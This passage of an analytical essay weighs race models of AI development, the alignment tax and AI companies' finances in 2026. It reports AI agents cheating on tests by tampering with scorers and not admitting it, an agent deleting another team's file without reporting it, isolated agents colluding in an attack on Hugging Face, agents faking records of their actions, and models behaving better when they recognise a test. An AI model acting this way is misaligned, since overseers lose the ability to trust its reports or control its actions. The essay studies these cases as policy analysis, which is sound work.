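Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay, and the hazard continues because the rival is still advancing. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes stable. In their main example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, that means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, and racing forever becomes stable when the average delay exceeds 15 years. With a less extreme hazard, news would have to arrive faster to prevent this.

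Below that limit, every race in the example ends, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so both may continue for a while past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. When firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay in learning this, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only what it can earn before it finds out.

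Trust matters separately. Each firm may now face a rival that never stops under any circumstances, and trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational instead. There are three zones:

- With low trust, nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop at once, or they may all race forever. Both outcomes are stable.
- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first if it expects its rival to hold out. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice what this zone requires, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 25%.

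Better transparency can make an early stop harder. The firms can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Faster news helps when one firm stops first, because that firm spends less time waiting for its rival. But it undermines an agreement to stop together, because a firm can keep racing past the agreed time until it has proof that its rival stopped, and the sooner that proof arrives, the less the firm loses by holding out for it.

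In the same example, with time measured in years and trust at about 8%, the firms can still agree to stop together if news takes three years on average, but both race until disaster if it takes one. A firm benefits from stopping first only if the average delay is below about seven months. Trust of 8% is enough here only because racing is so deadly.

This result is a reason to be careful with half-measures, but probably not to avoid monitoring. It depends on decisions being irreversible. In the September model, where firms can pause and resume, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder.

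### Why more information looked dangerous before

Armstrong and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms instead learn whether their rivals are holding back, and in most of the results this information helps.

That information is useful only to a firm that can respond to it. The teams in Armstrong's model cannot, so none of them can reward a rival's caution with caution of its own. The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, which rules out stopping, and that the slightest lead is enough to win.

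Even in their model, more information sometimes lowers the risk. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the capability range *μ* is also 0.5, the risk is 50% when nobody knows any capabilities, 78% when each team knows only its own, and 67% when everyone knows everything. With lower enmity, a team that can see it is behind has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can be safer.

It is hard to show restraint while hiding capability, because an inspector who confirms that a company has paused will usually also learn how advanced its models are. Inspections make a pause possible, but if they reveal that the companies are nearly level, they also make the pause more tempting to break.

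### Two countries, two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply similar reasoning to states in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline speed or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

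Accelerating against a cautious rival adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's payoff and subtracts *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 16 and an assurance game if *c* is above 16. Abraham and colleagues call the assurance game a coordination game. Despite the title of their study, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of two possibilities in it.

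They also consider a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn smaller returns until then. Suppose *c* is 10, so accelerating alone is worth a net 6 if AGI arrives. Suppose also that the cautious strategy earns 1 more in each round without AGI. If each country commits to one strategy for the whole race, mutual caution is stable only while the chance of AGI in a given round is below one in seven. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless the countries also come to see *c* as larger.

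In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

In the study by Abraham and colleagues, faster development brings the two countries no joint benefit and costs each of them *c*, so they never do better by both accelerating. Whenever they race in the one-shot model, both would prefer that neither had. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do benefit from faster progress, so under some conditions both prefer to race. A government that expects faster AI development to bring cures and growth sooner might likewise turn down a slowdown, even if China were certain to honour it.

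*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, uses the probability *q* that the winner loses control of its AI to determine when the race becomes an assurance game. If nobody builds superintelligence, neither side gains or loses anything. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it does not, so it prefers a joint pause when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. If *D* is nine times *W*, the race becomes an assurance game once *q* exceeds 10%. If *D* and *W* are equal, *q* must exceed 50%. A side's fear of being beaten by its rival does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much assurance the side needs before it will pause.

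In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further and argue that racing is not in a state's own interest. They think its benefits are overestimated and that racing makes a state's opponents more likely to race too. The second point depends on whether the opponents would otherwise have held back.

### When people disagree about the danger

All these results depend on how large the actors believe the hazard is. For executives who think it is low, as Zuckerberg and Huang seem to, racing is a deliberate choice. The obstacle to a slowdown is then disagreement about risk, which neither assurances nor inspections of rivals will resolve.

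Some people who warn about AI may still prefer racing to pacing. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, well below the 4% threshold in the example above. If the same risk is concentrated in two years, it is more than 5% a year, and both firms in the example prefer to pace. An executive's preference also depends on whether they see a disaster as the end of the company's profits or as something far worse.

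Some people in the debate see AI as a normal technology that spreads slowly and brings risks societies can manage with familiar tools. The political scientist James Fearon comes close to this view in a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by Perry World House and RAND. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), report his argument that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of.

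Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They think a race would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They show that Fearon's difficulty in defining superintelligence is no evidence that it is safe, but they do not show how large the hazard is.

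Surveys do not settle this either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The field has changed a lot since then, and an AI that seeks power would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The forum post reports two opinion polls. In a Pew poll from February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. None of these figures is a chance per year, which the thresholds require.

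Officials' beliefs have to be inferred from what they say and do. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They also note that Washington has loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government set on winning a race would not do. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no direct experience of it.

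People who believe the hazard is low can still disagree about how much a country gains by coming first. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology expects less danger but also a smaller prize. In the RAND model, both *c* and *A* − *B* are then small, and a country gains little by accelerating. Someone who thinks that AI will be easy to control and will decide which country dominates the world combines a small *c* with a huge *A* − *B*, which gives the strongest reason to race.

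Disagreement about the hazard can also cause a coordination failure among worried people. A rational company that believes the hazard is low will behave exactly like the rival in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. The more such companies there are, the less reason a worried company has to expect others to match its restraint. If trust falls far enough, the worried companies race too. A regulator could make sceptical companies slow down without changing their minds, but it would probably do so only if its officials believed the hazard was high.

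## What better alignment research achieves while developers race

Alignment research can lower the hazard on which all of these models depend. But a research result reduces risk only if the method works, the leading developers adopt it, and they do not use the extra safety to go faster. According to the coordination argument, competition hinders adoption and pushes developers to trade safety gains for speed.

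### How much of the gain goes into speed

In Gan's model of three racing developers, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept using half their computing power for capability research. Instead, they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. By moving faster, they give back about a quarter of the safety improvement. The part they give back is called the safety offset.

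A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard over the takeoff by at least 0.083, the 8.3% hurdle. When safety knowledge builds up faster, less hazard lies ahead, and a month of delay removes slightly less of it. Developers then speed up until another month of delay would again lower the total by 0.083.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original speed | Risk when developers race | Risk under a common rule |
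|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Main example | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

Developers offset between 26% and 34% of the gain from the improvements in the table. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 44% without any agreement on speed, so the strict claim that alignment progress is worthless without coordination is false in this model.

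Spending more on safety has a similar effect. Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. Because the model has diminishing returns, this fivefold increase makes developers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. If developers kept their original speed, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46%. Racing developers instead put all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk is 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%.

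In the same model, better safety research can also slow the race, so the offset is not a general law. When safety research is only 0.75 times as productive as in the main example, waiting achieves so little that developers race as fast as they can, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the level of the main example would cut the risk to 81% if developers kept racing at that speed, but it also makes waiting more worthwhile, so they slow down and the risk falls to 75%. Whether an improvement makes developers speed up or slow down therefore depends on how productive safety research already is. All these figures come from assumed inputs, not from the behaviour of real companies.

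### Faster safety makes restraint cheaper

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms and a safety threshold, faster safety progress favours restraint because firms that pace can then advance faster. In the earlier example, where safety advanced at 0.6 of the firms' maximum speed, pacing cost them four percentage points of profit growth a year. If safety advances at 0.9 of that speed, pacing costs them one percentage point a year.

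When safety advances at 0.9 instead of 0.6, pacing becomes sustainable at a hazard of 1% a year instead of 4%, and joint racing stops being stable above 3% instead of 12%. At a hazard of 5%, the firms could therefore get stuck in a race at the slower rate of safety progress but not at the faster one.

This result assumes that the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leading firm passes the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also study a hazard that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the firm's distance past the threshold. In that case, when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, a racing firm's distance past the threshold grows so slowly that the hazard stays low for a long time. If the hazard grows slowly enough with distance, joint racing remains stable even when the speed of safety progress is arbitrarily close to the firms' maximum speed.

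The two models differ mainly in what a developer loses by holding back. In Gan's model, a developer loses the same amount from a month's delay however good safety research is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that hold back also use better research to move faster, but they add no risk because they stay at the threshold. Real developers could do that only if they knew where the threshold was, which current tests cannot show.

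Governments might try to reduce the danger by making safety cheaper for chosen developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance, and calculated how they respond to changes in the price of computing power. In this model, subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the race safer. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm, because the subsidy also changes how the other companies compete.

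### Uneven adoption

Partial adoption of a safer method still reduces risk. In Gan's model, each of the three developers contributes a third of the hazard. If all of them adopted a method that halved their hazard, and none sped up, the risk would fall from 75% to 50%. If only two adopted it, the risk would fall to 60%. But even if two developers eliminated their hazard completely, the third would leave a 37% risk.

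The best recent data on how much developers differ come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported the rest of the ranking:

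| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with openly published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

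The figures do not establish that some companies know how to prevent most cheating and others do not bother, though that would fit the coordination argument. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the company that made a model explains only part of the difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and either fact could matter. Age cannot explain everything, because Gray Swan published its reports on two Gemini 4 models within a week of each other, and one cheated in 8.0% of runs and the other in 18.6%.

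Companies may also have different priorities. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test that plants hidden instructions in material an agent reads. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

The tracker also does not show whether a company declined to use a method or never had it. If OpenAI has kept its best techniques secret, its rivals don't use them because they don't know them. Competition would still be part of the cause, but rules requiring companies to use the best methods would not help until someone shared them.

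Anthropic's figures somewhat support a more hopeful view. The cheating rate of its models fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, without a treaty requiring it. An agent that deletes other people's files is a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. That reason is weaker for dangers that customers don't notice or that affect other people.

States may also use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled rival states developing a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with races between highly hostile rivals. In those races, safety research may arrive too late even if it succeeds.

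### How well the methods work

Many methods that developers could adopt are only partly effective. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether plain instructions stop cheating. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and checked each of the 1,518 attempts. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts with the ordinary prompt, for example by looking up published solutions, and in 8.5% with a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

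Adding an instruction is easy, so a good part of the problem in this test came from developers and users not doing it. The ordinary prompt had not told the models to avoid searching for solutions, so some of that 33.0% was arguably not disobedience. The remaining 8.5% is more worrying because it happened despite explicit prohibitions. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, though this may be partly chance, since each model had only 23 attempts per prompt.

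The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the same problem at the leading companies. It tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most did not admit it when asked. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute used another AI model to read each attempt and look for forbidden actions. Because this monitor misses some cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

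The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also involved a company that now leads Gray Swan's ranking, OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents could understand what OpenAI wanted. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", but it continued because of the impossible task and "peers doing it". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this passage.

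Good test results can also be hard to interpret. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) that suggests this can happen. They trained models on texts describing how evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

Proponents of the coordination argument hold that knowledge is less scarce than agreement to act on it. Researchers do have methods that greatly reduce cheating by models, and developers apply them unevenly. But no known method reliably stops cheating, and researchers can't be sure that a model will behave the same way in use as it did when it passed their tests. So even a perfectly enforced agreement to apply the best current methods would leave much of the problem unsolved.

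### The price of safety

Some alignment researchers hope to make coordination unnecessary by ensuring that developers give up little to make their systems safe. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Dung and Mai (2025) call it a safety tax in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and point out that the higher it is, the stronger the incentive to avoid it. Their extreme example is a promise to build only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, which would be safe but carries such a high tax that many developers would refuse.

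When the alignment tax is low, alignment methods can spread without any agreement between developers. Dung and Mai describe how this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It costs a moderate amount, makes models easier to use as well as less harmful, and has become a standard step in training.

How low the tax must be depends on how much a small lead is worth. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a team loses one unit of its score for each unit of safety. With two teams and a 50% risk of disaster, halving that loss is enough for both to choose full safety. Cutting corners then gives a team half as much advantage, and differences in capability usually decide the race anyway.

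Han and colleagues' model is less encouraging because its developers are equally capable and the faster one takes the whole prize. If unsafe work is only 1% faster, developers still cut corners against their joint interest when the chance of a setback is between 1% and 67%, so even a very small tax leaves the dilemma in place. Real AI companies probably fall between these two cases. Customers can switch to a better model later, so a lead of a few days is unlikely to decide the market.

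Competition can also make several safety methods fail at once. Dung and Mai imagine ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together. A developer unwilling to accept the tax may skip all the methods that impose it, so adding more of them gives little extra protection.

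### What coordination needs from research

Research can also help actors agree. Convincing evidence of danger might persuade sceptics like Zuckerberg and Huang, even though assurances about rivals would not. Evaluations can supply such evidence. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and, by Altman's account, led OpenAI to pause its own training. Evaluations are less persuasive when models recognise that they are being tested, because sceptics can then cite reassuring results that may mean little.

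An agreement also needs checks, and some rely on records of what AI systems have done. METR found that the agents in the July incident researched ways to fake, edit or delete records of their own actions, and built working techniques for faking some of them. The agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, not an inspector, but an inspector who relied on similar records would still need alignment researchers to make those records trustworthy.

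Finally, a slowdown without safety research only postpones the danger. Gan's common rule lowers the risk only because developers keep learning about safety while they wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants AI development to stop altogether, but only until researchers have solved alignment.

Gan's main example may overstate how much developers would learn during a very long slowdown. It assumes that a month of safety research teaches them as much with weak models as with strong ones. But MIRI's Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. If researchers can study some failures only in stronger models, years spent with weaker ones would teach them less than the example assumes.

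### Is the failure one of coordination or of alignment?

In 2021, two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, debated whether coordination failure is a separate problem from alignment. In the forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagined companies that gradually hand their management over to AI systems. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and grow faster and faster. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, and no company can stop this alone. Critch thought that competition drives this outcome and would continue even if any particular company or AI system were replaced, so making each system serve its own company would not be enough to prevent it.

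Christiano replied that the story describes a failure of intent alignment, because the AI systems are not trying to do what the people they work for want. People do not want to die, so a system trying to help them would warn them where the competition was heading. It could also help them negotiate a way out and protect their share of the wealth in the meantime.

Christiano is right that much of the danger in the race models comes from misalignment. Gan interprets the hazard as the danger of misaligned AI, so if researchers eliminated that danger at every speed of development, racing would no longer carry it. But Christiano's reply requires aligned systems to be about as competitive as misaligned ones. If they are slower or more expensive, owners who use them fall behind competitors, which brings back the alignment tax.

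Good advice may not be enough either. Hassabis and Amodei understand the race they are in and have said publicly that they would prefer a slower one, yet they continue. A perfectly loyal AI adviser could tell them little about this problem that they do not already know. It might still help, for example by working out a detailed agreement or checking whether a rival is keeping it. The dispute probably depends mainly on whether AI systems could do this well enough.

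Großmann's position is close to Critch's. He argues that people do not share one fixed set of values that AI could follow, that nobody can guarantee a complex system will behave as specified in every situation, and that aligned systems can still do harm together. For the last point, he cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations of several AI agents can achieve their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

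Großmann's argument against guarantees relies partly on proofs that checking a system's behaviour over all possible inputs is extremely hard or impossible. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrower systems may be easier to check. Developers can also reduce risk without a perfect guarantee. But small failure rates add up. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time will cheat in about eight of every thousand runs. Großmann concludes that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them.

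### When alignment and coordination reinforce each other

In Gan's figures, a common rule achieves nothing without safety learning, but across the three cases with safety learning, it achieves less as safety research becomes more productive. The rule lowers the risk by 82 percentage points when safety research is 0.75 times as productive as in the main example, by 69 points in the main example, and by 41 points when safety research is twice as productive. The toy calculation at the start was simpler. It multiplied a score for alignment by a score for coordination, so any progress on one made progress on the other more valuable.

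Alignment and coordination are therefore complements when alignment research is very weak, but become partial substitutes as it improves. Coordination likewise reduces the gain from better alignment research. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk by 31 points in a race, but by only about 2 points under a common rule, because little risk is left to remove.

Whether coordination or safety research is the binding constraint depends on how much coordination is realistic. Gan's full common rule reduces risk more than any improvement in safety research in the table, but it nearly halts capability research for almost six years. A common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year leaves a 47% risk, while doubling the productivity of safety research with no rule on speed leaves 44%. On these numbers, the two are worth about the same. The choice between them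 would then depend on which is easier to achieve, and Gan does not estimate how hard either would be.

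## How profit and investment shape companies' decisions about safety

The third premise of the coordination argument is that companies, states and regulators acting in their own interests will not close the gap between the risk they take and the risk they would choose together. For companies, this premise depends largely on whether caution costs them money. It always does in the race models, but real companies also deal with customers, investors, insurers and courts, some of whom reward caution.

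### How money reaches a safety decision

Frontier developers commit to buying computing power long before they have earned the money to pay for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months and $900.9 billion in infrastructure commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that pace, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors keep supplying money, and both depend on customers preferring its models to its rivals'.

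In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The next day the shares opened 34% higher, briefly taking the valuation above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The listing and a private sale together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which adds that OpenAI, which is still private, had lowered its own target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect very large profits later, and a delay that lets a rival take customers makes those profits less likely.

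Suppliers depend on the same spending. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for one quarter in November 2026, nearly all of it from data centres. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027. He concludes that a decision by these companies to slow down would probably affect the whole US economy, which gives governments a reason to dislike it too.

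Staff also have a financial stake, because AI companies pay them partly in shares. A researcher who argues for a delay may therefore be putting their own savings at risk.

Anthropic has tried to protect some decisions from this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public good. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. One share, held by the co-founders' company, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Other employees get a separate class of stock with a few limited votes and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

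Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asked who could make the company miss a revenue target. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that other companies' AI creates much of the same risk. This requirement directly addresses competition, since every developer in a race can make that argument at the same time.

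Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust's terms. To sue, they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, such a stake could cost on the order of $100 billion.

Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably afford such a delay. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so even if a delay wiped out a whole quarter's revenue, which is very unlikely, the company would lose about an eighth of its cash. The greater harm would be losing growth to competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

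### The market's reaction in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. On Monday AI shares fell. According to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, Nvidia fell 3.4%, losing $176.6 billion in market value, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, fell 7.3%. Martin sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive for companies not to act on their own warnings.

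That holds for chipmakers but not obviously for the companies that buy the chips. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by almost 2% on Monday morning, and that Microsoft and Meta also gained. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they have. Google is a frontier developer, so investors seem to have thought that a slowdown might be profitable for at least one company in the race.

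They were responding to the prospect of a joint slowdown, so the gains for Google and Microsoft fit the idea of a coordination failure.

The evidence is weak, though, because a lot else happened that Monday. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5%, and traders expected the central bank to raise rates. Nvidia was also already falling. It lost about $470 billion in value between 4 and 14 September, more than 60% of it before that Monday. Some of the earlier fall may have been a reaction to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. In late August, Nvidia had gained $441.5 billion in one day on a strong sales forecast, two and a half times what it lost on the Monday.

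Investors may also have doubted that anyone would slow down. Luria doubted it because no company had announced a halt to training. If most traders agreed with him, a real slowdown would cost chipmakers much more than the fall suggests.

### Two decisions about going public

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when the alarm spread. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not do so in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment" and saying the company had work to do on safety and alignment. Anthropic filed its prospectus six weeks later and went public in November. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is real but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

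Neither decision reveals much about the company's motives. OpenAI had other reasons to wait. *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists the cost of computing power, mounting losses and unstable valuations. OpenAI's lower target valuation in December also suggests that money was harder to raise, so a company that cared only about profit might have waited too. Anthropic's leaders could sincerely fear AI and still want the money if they think the world is safer with their company in the lead. And while its listing is postponed, OpenAI could keep training models as fast as before, with fewer public disclosures than a listed company has to make.

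The timing of Anthropic's warnings has attracted similar suspicion. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and three days later argued publicly for keeping the option to slow or pause AI. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. The accusation is hard to test because a truthful warning about a powerful product also advertises it.

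Anthropic's listing shows that public warnings did not scare investors away. The company told them in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit duties. Demand was strong enough in November for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares. Calling for a slowdown evidently did little to reduce that demand, at least while nobody had to slow down.

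### Companies that paid for caution

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes. In Gan's main example, a developer that delays for a month on its own loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, which would be around $41 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Either Anthropic was willing to accept a very large loss or, more likely, delaying one training run by a month costs much less than Gan's model implies. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to wait, because a stolen model would have helped its competitors.

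OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The pause followed a public failure, when continuing as before would also have hurt the company.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some performance when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can run a published model without the developer's filters, so the choice of training data matters more than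 it does for a model kept on the company's own servers.

Moonshot's sacrifice was real but modest. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored 33%, and in December it ranked first among models with published weights, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's example contradicts the common claim that Chinese developers will never sacrifice anything for safety, but it does not show that they would make a large sacrifice.

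Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was potentially much more expensive. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the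 ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic warned investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Even so, its annual revenue pace rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, though revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

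A government, not a competitor, imposed this penalty on a company that wanted tighter limits than its customer would accept. Even if AI companies stopped competing with one another, a state could still penalize them for being cautious.

### When safety pays

Courts can make carelessness expensive without any agreement between developers, and companies that expect to pay for harm they cause have less reason to race, whatever their rivals do. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

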